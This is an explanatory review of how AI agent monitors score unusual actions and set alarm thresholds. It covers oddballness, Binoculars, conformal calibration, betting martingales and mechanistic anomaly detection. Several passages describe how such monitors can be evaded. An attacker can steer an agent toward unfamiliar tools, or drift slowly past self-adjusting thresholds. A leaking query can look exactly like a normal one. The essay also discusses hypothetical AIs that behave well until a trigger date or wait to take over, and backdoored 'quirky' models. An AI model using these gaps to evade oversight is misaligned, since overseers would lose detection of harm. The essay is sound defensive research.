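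Graliński and colleagues tested how well the score finds grammatical errors, using language models not trained for the task. They measured F0.5, a variant of the F1 score that gives more weight to precision. With Mistral 7B, replacing probability with oddballness raised F0.5 from 41.9 to 46.6 on Czech and from 31.4 to 36.7 on German. On one set of essays by learners of English, the best unsupervised combination reached 43.2, while a detector trained on labelled errors reached 72.9.

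The best threshold varied less for oddballness than for probability, which may be the more useful result for a monitor. Across six datasets in five languages, the best oddballness threshold for Mistral ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, while the best probability threshold varied fifty-fold. A monitor's builder could more plausibly use one oddballness threshold for several kinds of work.

The score is still computed as if the model's probabilities were accurate. On the learners' essays, the small model GPT-2 did slightly better than the much larger Mistral. Graliński and colleagues suggest that language models flag correct words when the writing is not fluent, which would be a form of benign novelty.

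### Context the monitor cannot see

Some actions look improbable only because the monitor does not know what the user asked for. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, describe the same problem in detecting AI-written text and call it "the capybara problem". AI-written text usually has low perplexity. But when someone asks GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, the answer has high perplexity for a detector that never saw the request, so the detector attributes it to a human.

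Their detector, Binoculars, runs two similar language models over the text and computes

$$B = \frac{\log \text{perplexity}}{\log \text{cross-perplexity}}$$

Binoculars uses two models and divides the text's average surprisal under one of them by the average surprisal that one model would give to tokens drawn from the other's predictions. The divisor estimates how surprising any machine's continuation would be at the same points. The capybara text scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901 between machine and human text. On three datasets of news, stories and student essays, Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human ones.

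An agent monitor would treat a high ratio as a warning sign, because the actions are then more surprising than its models predict for a similar agent. This would help when a request makes a whole run unpredictable, such as drafting names for a hundred imaginary products. Hans and colleagues did not test source code, which is much of what agents write. The ratio also rises when the underlying models are weak. Binoculars often misclassified machine text as human in languages such as Urdu and Bulgarian, probably because its models write those languages poorly. An agent monitor would raise false alarms wherever its models were similarly weak.

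The ratio does not make up for a request that the monitor cannot read. Suppose a customer asks a company to erase her data, and an employee passes this on to the agent. Without the request, the monitor assigns the deletion a surprisal of 6.64 bits against an expected 0.22, the same as for a deletion that nobody wanted. If the monitor reads the request and raises the deletion's probability to 0.9, the surprisal falls to 0.15 bits. Reading the request can also expose misbehaviour, as it did in the earlier example, where the agent was asked for a supplier's phone number and made a salary query.

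The real instructions are therefore better than any estimate of their effect, when the monitor can get them. But the monitor needs to separate the user's request from other text that the agent reads. If it treats an email planted by an attacker as an instruction, a deletion that the email calls for also becomes predictable. Some monitors, such as TraceAegis, never have access to the prompts.

### The three cases again

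The table below shows three of these corrections applied to the earlier examples. The background model comes from the monitor's own probabilities with 15% of the actions replaced at random, following Ren and colleagues. The Binoculars ratio uses the monitor as both models, so it is surprisal divided by expected surprisal.

| Action | Surprisal (bits) | Likelihood ratio (bits) | Oddballness | Surprisal ÷ expected | Harmful? |
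|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a file | 5.64 | 2.18 | 0.95 | 25.4 | No |
| Delete customer records | 6.64 | 3.05 | 0.97 | 29.9 | Yes |
| Ordinary search query | 6.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | No |
| Salary query, to leak | 6.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Call the new calendar tool | 9.97 | 6.24 | 0.997 | 9.9 | No |

All three corrections stop the monitor from flagging the ordinary searches, but they also stop it from flagging the salary query. The salary query has the same probability as the other 63 searches, so no function of the monitor's probabilities can distinguish it from them. Subtracting compressed size would not help either, unless the salary query were unusually long or short.

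The calendar call still scores above the deletion in two of the three corrected columns. A better-informed background model would make this worse. One built on data from companies where agents call calendar tools half the time would subtract only 1 bit, leaving 8.97. The call's score drops to zero only if the background model assigns it the same probability as the monitor does, and then a call to an unknown payment tool would probably score zero too.

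Dividing by expected surprisal ranks the deletion above the calendar call, but only because the file task is so regular that any action other than reading has many times the expected surprisal. Even a harmless file write scores 25.4. The ranking reverses when the ratio is calculated over a whole run, as Binoculars does for text. A file run with 19 reads and one deletion has a ratio of 1.7, while a normal run with the calendar tool averages 9.0.

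### Measuring ignorance separately

None of these corrections tells the monitor that its probabilities for the calendar task are wrong. One way to find out is to train several copies of a model, called an ensemble, and see whether they agree. If copy $m$ predicts $p_m$ and the average prediction is $\bar p$, then

$$H(\bar p) \;=\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}(p_m\|\bar p)$$

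The first term on the right is the average entropy of the copies' predictions. The second, the mutual information, measures how much the copies disagree and serves as an estimate of ignorance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) compared measures of this type and confirmed that mutual information works best for OOD detection. A measure of disagreement about the most likely answer did better for choosing which new examples a person should label.

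In the search task, every copy would learn that the 64 queries are equally likely, so the disagreement would be zero and all 6 bits would count as entropy. In the calendar task, suppose one copy gives reading, writing and calling the tool probabilities of 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001, while another gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The average prediction has an entropy of 1.58 bits, of which 0.39 come from disagreement. The disagreement depends only on the situation, whereas surprisal also depends on the action the agent then takes.

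The method's weakness is that copies trained on the same old logs may all make the same mistake. If every copy gives the calendar call a probability of 0.001, their agreement makes the monitor appear well informed. Experiments with image models suggest this is a real danger. Ren and colleagues tested a score that combines five generative models and penalises disagreement among their likelihoods. In distinguishing digits from clothing, it had an AUROC of 0.221, better than a single model's 0.089 but still far below chance. An ensemble of 20 classifiers reached 0.857 on the same images, but it needed labels for the types of clothing. On the DNA fragments, the five generative models scored 0.628, almost the same as a single model.

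### Unfamiliar and anomalous as two outputs

*Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (Willibald and Lee, 2025) describes a robot monitor that runs two checks in order. The robot learns a task from a few human demonstrations. For each part of the task, the monitor fits a probability model to the position, orientation and speed of the robot's hand and the forces on it.

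1. The monitor computes how probable the hand's current position and orientation are. If the value is lower than for any point in the demonstrations, it reports that it is not confident.
2. If the position is familiar, it predicts the speed and force that should go with it and computes the Mahalanobis distance of the actual values from that prediction. A distance greater than any in the demonstrations counts as an anomaly.

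The robot responds to either result only after it has persisted for several cycles. After an anomaly, the robot stops and looks for a recovery it has already learned, or prompts a person to demonstrate one. When an object slipped out of the gripper in one test, the force on the hand dropped suddenly and the robot stopped after 300 milliseconds. If the monitor is not confident, the robot continues under the supervision of a person, who can help or stop it at any time. The data from this supervised period are used to improve the model.

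A monitor for software agents could work the same way, by checking whether its logs cover the situation (the type of task and the available tools) before scoring the action. The logs cover file work, so the deletion's 6.64 bits would count as an anomaly. The calendar task uses a tool that isn't in the logs, so the monitor would report an unfamiliar situation and ignore the 9.97 bits. A reviewer could then check once whether the company had approved the tool, and the answer would apply to every later call.

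A single score cannot direct reviewers like this. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that likelihood ratios, complexity corrections and typicality tests all reduce a model's output to one or a few numbers. Their method keeps a list of likelihoods for different groups of variables, which can show where a change occurred. But the test needs a batch of cases, so it could detect a shift in an agent's work but could not judge a single action.

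Some scores that make bad alarms might make good first steps. Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly all of Feng and colleagues' harmless Swahili conversations. These flags were false alarms about misconduct, but they correctly identified conversations of a kind that was new to the monitor.

A monitor that ignores unfamiliar cases because its scores there are unreliable will miss any harm that occurs in them. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 runs are harmful, that half of these occur in unfamiliar situations, and that the monitor catches 8 of the 10 in familiar ones. Its recall is then 40%. Its false-alarm rate would fall, because harmless unfamiliar runs would no longer set it off, so the builder might take the change for an improvement. An attacker could also escape the monitor by steering the agent towards a tool it had never used. Willibald and Lee's method avoids this by bringing in a supervisor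 when a position is unfamiliar, but it depends on having one available.

An agent can misuse an approved tool. For example, it could use the calendar tool to invite an outsider to a confidential meeting. The monitor needs records of normal calendar use to recognise that as odd. Until it has them, someone has to check the individual calls or limit what the agent may do with the tool.

The first step also depends on the monitor's inputs. Willibald and Lee's monitor judges familiarity only from the position and orientation of the robot's hand, so it would treat a new object in a familiar place as familiar. The salary query would pass both steps for a similar reason. Search is familiar work and 6 bits is its normal score, so a monitor without data on who asked for the query has no grounds for either output.

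## What does a calibrated alarm threshold guarantee?

A monitor's builder has to decide how high a score must be to raise an alarm. Conformal calibration sets this threshold from the scores of normal runs, with a proven limit on false alarms. The proof assumes nothing about how the score works or how well the monitor models the agent, so it applies to almost any monitor, but it doesn't show whether the monitor detects misbehaviour.

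### The twentieth run

Suppose a builder has 19 normal runs that were not used to train the monitor, and will accept false alarms on 5% of normal runs. The builder gives each run a single score, such as its highest surprisal at any step, and sets the threshold at the largest of the 19 scores. A new run triggers an alarm only if it scores above all of them. If the new run is also normal and similar to the others, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is 1/20, or 5%.

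With $n$ normal runs and a false-alarm budget $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 99 runs and a 5% budget, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. With only 18 runs, $k$ is 19 and there is no 19th score, so the builder can guarantee the 5% budget only with a monitor that never raises an alarm. The same rule can be stated using a conformal p-value, which is the share of all $n+1$ scores, including the new run's own, that are at least as high as the new run's. The monitor raises an alarm if the p-value is $\alpha$ or less.

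The argument requires the runs to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. If a company approves a calendar tool just before the twentieth run, the runs are no longer exchangeable, because a run that uses the tool can only come last.

Steps within a run are rarely exchangeable, since each depends on the ones before. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) avoids this by using only the highest score from each robot run, so the runs must be exchangeable but the steps need not be. It warns that changed surroundings, worn hardware or drifting sensors can still invalidate the guarantee. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, adds up how much a robot's successive plans disagree and sets the threshold from the totals of successful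 runs. Agia proves that this limits the chance of a false alarm at any point in a new successful run, if that run comes from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold.

Robotics researchers often use such thresholds outside these conditions. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates on familiar tasks and tests on new ones. It acknowledges that exchangeability then holds only approximately, and describes this as standard practice. But the guarantee doesn't limit how much the false alarm rate can rise when the new tasks differ from the familiar ones by an unknown amount.

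### An average over all the work

Even when the runs are exchangeable, the guarantee covers only the average false-alarm rate across all of them. Suppose 95% of an agent's runs are routine file work, which never triggers an alarm, and 5% are database migrations, of which the monitor flags one in five. The overall false-alarm rate is 1%, but the rate for migrations is 20%. The high scores of normal migrations also raise the single threshold, which weakens oversight of the file work.

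Kumar and colleagues tested CURA, their monitor for a computer-use agent. It flagged 6.6% of successful runs overall, but none of the 20 in the image editor and 7 of the 65 (10.8%) on tasks involving several applications. With so few runs in each group, these differences could be due to chance.

A builder can calibrate each kind of work separately, so that the guarantee holds within each group. Every group then needs at least 19 normal runs to limit false alarms to 5%, and 99 to limit them to 1%. An agent with 20 kinds of work would need at least 1,980 runs for the 1% limit. Kumar and colleagues had 290 successful runs, but only 13 were in the email program and 15 in the media player, too few for a separate 5% threshold in either. A kind of work the agent has just begun has no normal runs, so it can't have its own threshold.

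Groups can also be stages of a run. *ReAP* (2026), a method for monitoring robots, tests thresholds that change during a task, because normal scores also change. Domberg and Schildbach's robot arm had a higher prediction error during normal fetching than during a fault while it held the ball. A separate threshold for holding could have caught the fault without flagging the fetching. A software agent's run has no fixed length, however, so a monitor would need to identify the stage by something other than elapsed time.

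ReAP computes two scores, one for a failure in progress and one for a predicted failure, and raises an alarm if either crosses its own threshold. The two thresholds are calibrated separately. If each has a 5% false-alarm rate, together they could flag up to 10% of normal runs.

### How sure can the builder be?

The 5% is also an average over the possible sets of calibration runs, and the true false-alarm rate depends on which set the builder collected. With 19 runs, the true rate exceeds 10% whenever none of them scores in the top tenth of normal scores, which happens with probability $0.9^{19}$, or about 14%.

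Kumar and colleagues use a procedure called Learn-then-Test to control this risk:

1. They divide the successful runs into a fitting set and a calibration set, fit the monitor on the first, and make no further changes to it.
2. They list possible thresholds from highest to lowest.
3. Starting with the highest, they count how many of the $n$ calibration runs would trigger an alarm. If the count is $k$, they calculate the probability of so few alarms if the true false-alarm rate were $\alpha$:

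$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{n-i}$$

4. If this probability is at most 5%, the threshold passes and they try the next one down. They stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed. If even the highest fails, they have no certified threshold.

Trying many thresholds does not increase the risk of error. False alarms become more common as the threshold falls, so the procedure fails only if it accepts the first threshold whose true false-alarm rate is over the budget. The chance of that is at most 5%, so the builder can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is within the budget.

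This confidence requires more data. If no calibration run triggers an alarm, the probability in step 3 is $(1-\alpha)^n$, which has to be 0.05 or less. These are the smallest numbers of normal runs that each method needs:

| False-alarm budget | Conformal threshold (on average) | Learn-then-Test (95% confidence, no false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

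One false alarm among the calibration runs raises the number of runs required from 29 to 46 for a 10% budget, and from 299 to 473 for a 1% budget. Only four of the ten application groups in Kumar and colleagues' data have at least 29 successful runs, even before any are set aside for fitting. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that minimum sample sizes of this kind are older than language-model monitoring. They come from Neyman–Pearson classification, which limits the rate of one type of error while minimising the other.

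Kumar and colleagues checked the method by randomly splitting their 290 successful runs into fitting, calibration and test sets 200 times. With a 10% budget, the false-alarm rate on the test runs averaged 5.6% and exceeded 10% in 4.5% of the splits. The method worked as intended, but all the runs came from one agent on one benchmark. The average was below the budget because the threshold is set cautiously to make exceeding 10% unlikely, which also makes it miss more failures.

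### What the certificate omits

Kumar and colleagues stress that the certificate does not guarantee that the monitor will detect failures, that the agent has done its task correctly or that the agent is safe. The certificate also stops being valid when the work changes, as happened when a stronger model took over the planning.

A calibrated threshold can guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate even for a monitor that gives each run a random score, but that monitor would catch only 5% of harmful runs.

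A monitor can also meet a false-alarm budget by never raising an alert. *PrefixGuard* (2026) tests monitors that warn of failure while a language-model agent is still working. With a 10% budget, 25 of 48 trained monitors raised no alert on any test run, including all 12 on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks. These monitors sort unfinished runs into a limited number of risk levels, and successful runs reached the highest level so often that alerting at that level alone would have exceeded the budget. On τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, one version worked well, with 83.7% recall and a false-alarm rate of 8.8%. Another version had a false-alarm rate of 11.2%, because a rate measured on a limited number of test runs can exceed the budget by chance.

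Limiting missed failures requires labelled failures. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) studies robots that follow spoken or written instructions. It uses one binomial test for false alarms on successful runs and another for missed failures on failed runs, and it sets no threshold if none passes both. By the arithmetic above, certifying that a monitor misses at most 10% of failures takes at least 29 labelled failures, all of them detected. The guarantee would cover only failures like those 29, not a new kind of misconduct.

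### Checking again and again

If a monitor checks every step and each normal step has a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a normal 100-step run has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Calibrating the threshold on the highest score in each run controls this chance for a single run. It does not help a company that wants to monitor a service for months to find out whether the agent's overall behaviour has changed.

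One solution treats monitoring as a series of bets. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain the method with a bettor who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the data have changed. If they have not, each new p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One possible bet multiplies the bettor's money by $1.5 - p$, so a p-value of 0.05 increases it by 45% and a p-value of 0.95 reduces it by 45%. The average multiplier is exactly 1, which makes the bet fair. After $t$ observations the bettor has

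$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1.5 - p_i)$$

Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale, because its expected next value equals its current value. Ville's inequality, published in 1939, limits how often it can grow large:

$$P(M_t \ge c \text{ at any time } t) \le \frac{1}{c}$$

To see why, suppose each bettor stops on reaching 20 units. Fair bets cannot raise the bettors' average holdings above the starting 1 unit, so on average at most one bettor in 20 can reach 20 units. A monitor that raises an alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however long it runs and however often someone checks it. Nine consecutive p-values of 0.05 would trigger it.

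Kumar and colleagues also tried a martingale within single runs, in place of their running total. With a 10% false-alarm budget, it flagged 9.7% of successful runs. It raised alarms earlier than the running total but caught fewer failures.

### Betting against a set of models

In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) do not assume exchangeability, which they consider generally unsuitable when each event depends on earlier ones. Their monitor bets directly against a model's predictions. The model gives a range of plausible probabilities for each situation instead of a single estimate, and a bet counts as fair only if its expected payoff is at most 1 for every probability in the range.

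The running example is a walker on a line who tries to step left or right and sometimes slips the other way. According to the model, an attempt to step right succeeds between 65% and 85% of the time. A bet on these attempts could multiply the bettor's money by 1.1 after each success and by 0.4 after each slip. The bet is fair because its expected payoff under the model is at most $0.85 \times 1.1 + 0.15 \times 0.4 = 0.995$. If a wind missing from the model raises the success rate to 95%, the money tends to grow, and it reaches 20 units after about 67 steps if the walker only tries to step right.

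Surprise scores can miss the same wind. It lowers the success rate of steps to the left to 55%, while the model's central estimate for both directions is 75%. If the walker steps left and right equally often, 75% of steps succeed overall, as the model predicts. A monitor that uses only the probability the model gave each outcome, as surprisal does, then can't detect the wind, but one that also records the walker's position can.

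Kurečka and colleagues tested their monitors on 925 combinations of simulated environment and model. When the model was right, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in every case. When the model was wrong, they counted misses only among runs in which a monitor that knew the true probabilities raised an alarm. Their main method missed 5.0% of these runs, compared with 15.8% for a monitor based on predicted probabilities alone and 21.5% for one that learned every transition separately. In the grid environments, adding the walker's position nearly doubled detections. All the environments were formal models with known probabilities, and none involved a language-model agent.

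A builder can use a range of probabilities to express uncertainty about what the agent will do. Suppose the builder of the monitor in the earlier example sets the probability of a calendar call between 0.0005 and 0.002. A bet that pays 250 on a call and 0.5 on anything else is then fair, and a single harmless call triggers the alarm. Under Kurečka and colleagues' definition, this is not a false alarm, because the model was wrong. If the builder instead allows any probability from 0 to 1, a fair bet can pay at most 1 on a calendar call, so no number of calls can trigger an alarm. Calls to an unapproved payment tool would also never trigger an alarm if the builder were equally unsure about them.

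### Adapting to harmless change

An ordinary test of exchangeability raises an alarm over any lasting change, even a harmless one. WATCH is meant to avoid this. Prinster and colleagues describe a hospital system that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. If more young adults arrive, the predictions remain good, because the training data include many of them and their risk is easy to predict. The predictions become unreliable if the patients become much older than those in the training data, or if a new strain makes children severely ill.

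WATCH runs two martingales side by side. One examines only the inputs, such as the patients' ages, and grows when they change. The other examines the prediction errors. When the inputs have changed enough, the second test starts to reweight its calibration data so that they resemble the new inputs. If $v_i$ are the scores and $v_{n+1}$ is the newest, the p-value becomes

$$p = \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[v_i \ge v_{n+1}], \qquad w_i \propto \frac{g(x_i)}{f(x_i)}$$

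(The full version breaks ties at random.) Here $f$ is the old density of the inputs and $g$ is the new one. WATCH estimates their ratio by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones.

Suppose an agent's 1,000 calibration runs include 900 of file work and 100 of coding. A threshold that flags 10 of the file runs and 40 of the coding runs has a false-alarm rate of 5%. If coding grows to half the work, the same threshold flags 20.6% of normal runs. Reweighting corrects for this change by giving each coding run in the calibration set a weight of 5 and each file run a weight of 5/9, then raising the threshold until the weighted false-alarm rate is 5% again.

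The combination of results also suggests what has changed. If only the input test reacts, the change is mild and WATCH raises no alarm. If both react, the inputs have changed too much for reweighting to work. If only the error test reacts, the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

Prinster and colleagues tested this on a survey of medical spending by shifting the sample towards younger and better-educated people after the 500th test case. Although the share of outcomes within the predicted ranges never fell below the 90% target, the ordinary martingale raised unnecessary alarms, while the weighted one did not. They also tested it on CIFAR-10 by brightening some of the photographs. Only the ordinary martingale raised an alarm when the brightening was slight and more than half the photographs were unchanged. WATCH raised one too when the brightening was strongest and 30% were unchanged.

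Adapting did not slow WATCH down when the relation between inputs and outcomes changed. On the medical data, WATCH detected such a change after an average of 116 cases, compared with 115 for the ordinary martingale and 537 for an earlier method that tracks the rate of prediction errors. But on slightly corrupted images, WATCH missed a few more alarms than the ordinary martingale. WATCH's guarantee is also approximate in practice, because it keeps reusing one calibration set, which has to be large enough to represent the true distribution of scores.

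Prinster and colleagues mention AI agents only as future work. Their method would most naturally extend to agents by treating the agent's situation as the input and its next action as the outcome to predict. A monitor could then adapt to a new mix of familiar tasks and still react if the agent began to act differently on those tasks.

Reweighting works only where the old and new data overlap. If no old runs involved a calendar tool, $f(x)$ is zero for runs that do, and there is nothing to reweight. WATCH is designed to raise an alarm sooner in such cases, because its predictions have become too vague to be useful. Such an alarm is a good reason to collect more data, but it is not evidence of misconduct.

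WATCH could also adapt to misconduct, because Prinster and colleagues count a change as benign if the predictions remain reliable. For example, an attacker might gradually get an agent to spend more of its time on salary queries. If old logs contained enough legitimate salary queries, the monitor would probably treat the change as a new mix of familiar work.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

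*The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) examines this danger in monitors that continually adjust their own thresholds. In a common version, the threshold $\theta$ rises after each alarm and falls slightly after each step without one:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,(a_t - \alpha)$$

Here $a_t$ is 1 if step $t$ triggered an alarm and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Adding up the changes over $T$ steps gives

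$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t = \alpha + \frac{\theta_{T+1}-\theta_1}{\eta T}$$

As long as the threshold stays within a fixed range, the last term shrinks towards zero and the alarm rate approaches $\alpha$, whatever the agent does. If the agent slowly went from harmless work to constant misconduct, a monitor with a 1% target would still flag about 1% of its steps. An operator who watched only the alarm rate would see nothing wrong. *The Price of Self-Calibration* cites experiments in which monitors based on world models absorbed slow drift in an agent's observations, and some agents collapsed before the monitor raised an alarm.

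### What a calibrated score means

Calibrating a single threshold does not change the order of the scores, so the harmless calendar call still ranks above the deletion of customer records and the AUROC stays the same. Separate thresholds for each kind of work can change the order, but only once the builder has normal runs that use the calendar tool.

A conformal p-value of 0.01 means that about one in a hundred normal runs of a known kind would score at least as high. The chance that the agent misbehaved is not necessarily 99%. By Bayes' rule, it also depends on how common misbehaviour is and how often misbehaviour produces such a score, and neither can be estimated from a calibration set of normal runs.

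## Does looking inside the agent's model tell new situations from new motives?

In the earlier search task, the salary query gets the same score whether the agent runs it for a payroll clerk or to leak the data, but the computation that led to it may differ. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for such differences by flagging outputs that the model reached through unusual internal computation, even if the input and output both look ordinary.

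A monitor that looks inside a model can still flag harmless behaviour because it is new. The Mahalanobis score that flagged Feng and colleagues' harmless Swahili conversations also used internal activations. Mechanistic anomaly detection can do better only if harmless new work mostly uses familiar mechanisms and misconduct uses unfamiliar ones.

### The diamond and the cameras

The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes a diamond in a vault, cameras, and an AI model that predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. The model may predict the same picture whether the diamond stays in place or a thief tampers with the cameras. Someone who uses these predictions to choose a plan for guarding the diamond could therefore pick one that only makes the diamond look safe.

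ARC proposes first explaining, in terms of the model's internal workings, why it predicts a steady image of the diamond in cases without tampering. The explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. In a new case, the monitor checks whether this explanation still holds. If a thief swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames, the image stays the same but the explanation fails.

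The same test might expose an AI that behaves well only as long as it has to. In an interview with Filan (2023), the ARC researcher Mark Xu describes an AI that checks the date before each decision and turns against people on day 50. If training ends on day 40, the date check always gives the same result during training, and any explanation of the AI's good behaviour has to rely on that. On day 50 the result changes and the explanation fails, so the monitor has grounds for an alarm even if nobody can see the harm.

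In practice, an outcome can have several explanations, and the builder may not know which are acceptable. ARC suggests assuming only that the bad ones account for at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of the training cases. If reason $k$ accounts for a share $p_k$, the monitor computes, for a new case $x$,

$$\min_{S:\ \sum_{k\in S} p_k \,\ge\, 1-\varepsilon} \text{(share of the outcome on } x \text{ that the reasons in } S \text{ explain)}$$

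and raises an alarm if the result is low. Suppose that in 99% of training cases nobody tries to steal the diamond, in 0.9% a lock stops the thief, and in 0.1% a guard does. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.5%, the monitor can leave out the guard and still cover 99.9% of cases, so it flags any new case in which a guard stops a thief. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05%, it has to include the guard, and the case passes. A defence that never occurred in training has a share of zero, so no positive $\varepsilon$ can clear it.

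### Harmful and harmless novelty

ARC recognises this difficulty. If the training data contain no robberies, a clever new defence and camera tampering are both unusual reasons for the diamond to appear safe, and the monitor may rate both as equally suspicious. More mundane changes could have the same effect. Xu mentions a system whose training data all date from before 2024. When it first encounters a 2024 date, something that was constant throughout training changes, as it does for the AI that turns on day 50.

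Xu answered that new inputs don't always need new mechanisms. A model that has learned to add can use the same algorithm on larger numbers than it has seen, and an AI journalist can cover a coup for the first time the way it covers other news. Filan replied that someone learning a new board game reasons as before only at a very general level, and at that level, an AI that has always been waiting for a chance to take over is also reasoning as before when it acts. Xu called this "an extremely valid objection". A definition of "the same mechanism" broad enough to include learning a new game would miss the takeover attempt, while a narrow one would raise false alarms over new games. It is unclear whether any definition in between avoids both errors.

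One reply is that extra alarms are acceptable as long as they include all the harmful cases. ARC suggests that a developer worried about deception could flag every unfamiliar situation and supervise them more closely. Xu argues that such alarms would be rare if new cases come from the same distribution as the reference data. A mechanism that never appeared in a million clean samples should appear in only about one in a million new cases.

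That estimate is for a single rare mechanism, and an agent's work may involve many. Suppose a tenth of the work consists of 100,000 rare tasks, each with its own mechanism and a one-in-a-million probability. A million samples would miss about 37% of these tasks, so the monitor would flag 3.7% of all new work. Ten million samples would nearly eliminate the alarms, as Xu's argument implies. But more old data would not help with a calendar tool that the company has just approved, and Xu treats such changes as a separate problem.

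The reply also assumes that supervisors can judge the flagged cases. ARC concedes that they may be unable to in some high-stakes situations, and that even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe. If the reference data already contain misconduct that nobody noticed, the monitor will have learned to treat it as normal, so some harmful cases will not raise an alarm.

ARC's most ambitious reply is to use several sensors. Suppose the diamond also rests on a pressure plate. The camera and the plate agree because the diamond is still there, whether nobody tried to steal it or a new defence stopped the thief. A thief who tampers with the sensors has to fake both readings. The monitor could therefore accept new ways of keeping the diamond in place, as long as its presence still explains why the readings agree. This would distinguish harmless novelty from tampering instead of tolerating false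 alarms, but it requires detailed explanations of a model's behaviour that nobody can yet produce. In a 2026 account of ARC's research, an ARC researcher calls mechanistic anomaly detection "optional" and says that it has mostly been set aside for now. The researcher adds that nobody has yet turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

### Easy questions, hard questions and a faulty rule

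Experiments use simpler substitutes for an explanation, usually statistics of a model's activations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested whether these substitutes can tell a new situation from a new way of reasoning. They trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions on subjects such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text. If the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names, the model was to answer correctly, and if it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names, to follow a faulty rule that sometimes gave the right answer.

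They fitted the detectors only to Alice-like prompts from the easiest quarter of the questions, then tested them on both kinds of prompt from the hardest quarter, with names the detectors had not seen. All the test questions were therefore unfamiliar, but only the Bob-like prompts called for a different way of answering.

The detectors combined various measurements with various scores. Some used activations, and others used attribution, which estimates how much the answer would change if one part of the network were replaced by its average activity. The scores included Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a case is with how isolated its neighbours are. A score called quantum entropy also used the unlabelled test questions, to find directions in which they varied more than the easy ones. These are average AUROCs for telling Bob-like prompts from Alice-like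 ones:

| Measurement and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Activations, quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Detector performance varied widely between tasks. On addition, subtraction and multiplication, the best detectors had an AUROC of 1.000 with both models. On city populations, the average across detectors was 0.909 with Mistral but only 0.494 with Llama, which is no better than guessing, even though Llama had learned the faulty rule. On sentiment, the average was close to 0.5 with both models. Trying several detectors did not solve the problem, because tasks that were hard for one were usually hard for the others. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks.

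There is some evidence that the detectors responded to more than the answer. With Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where the correct method and the faulty rule gave the same answer, and 0.790 where they gave different ones. But the detectors may have reacted partly to the names. In an earlier version of the test, every normal prompt named Alice and every quirky one named Bob, so a detector could succeed just by flagging prompts without "Alice". EleutherAI, the research group behind both versions, reported an average AUROC of 0.95 on the earlier version and significantly worse results with the same method after varying the names.

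Johnston and colleagues' results do not show how much the scores rose simply because the questions got harder. They report AUROCs comparing hard Alice-like prompts with hard Bob-like ones, which stay the same if difficulty raises both sets of scores equally. Suppose scores average 0 on easy Alice-like prompts, 3 on hard Alice-like ones and 5 on hard Bob-like ones, all normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags 1% of the easy prompts also flags 75% of the hard Alice-like ones. Johnston and colleagues do not report false-alarm rates of this kind.

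EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's activations suggest that the effect depends on the task. In the middle of the network, hard Alice-like prompts were clearly separate from easy ones for city populations, but not for sentiment. In the population plots, difficulty and the faulty rule also shifted the activations in different directions, so the activations contained the information needed to tell them apart. But a detector fitted only to easy Alice-like prompts has no data to show which direction is harmless, and a shift in either direction increases the Mahalanobis distance.

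The hard science questions also differed from the easy ones in their correct answers, over 99% of which were "true" in the easy set and "false" in the hard one. Mistral's detectors averaged only 0.524 on the science questions, and Johnston and colleagues suggest that this reversal may have contributed to the low score. It can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral's detectors did well on the population questions, which had a similar reversal.

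### Can trusted examples account for the output?

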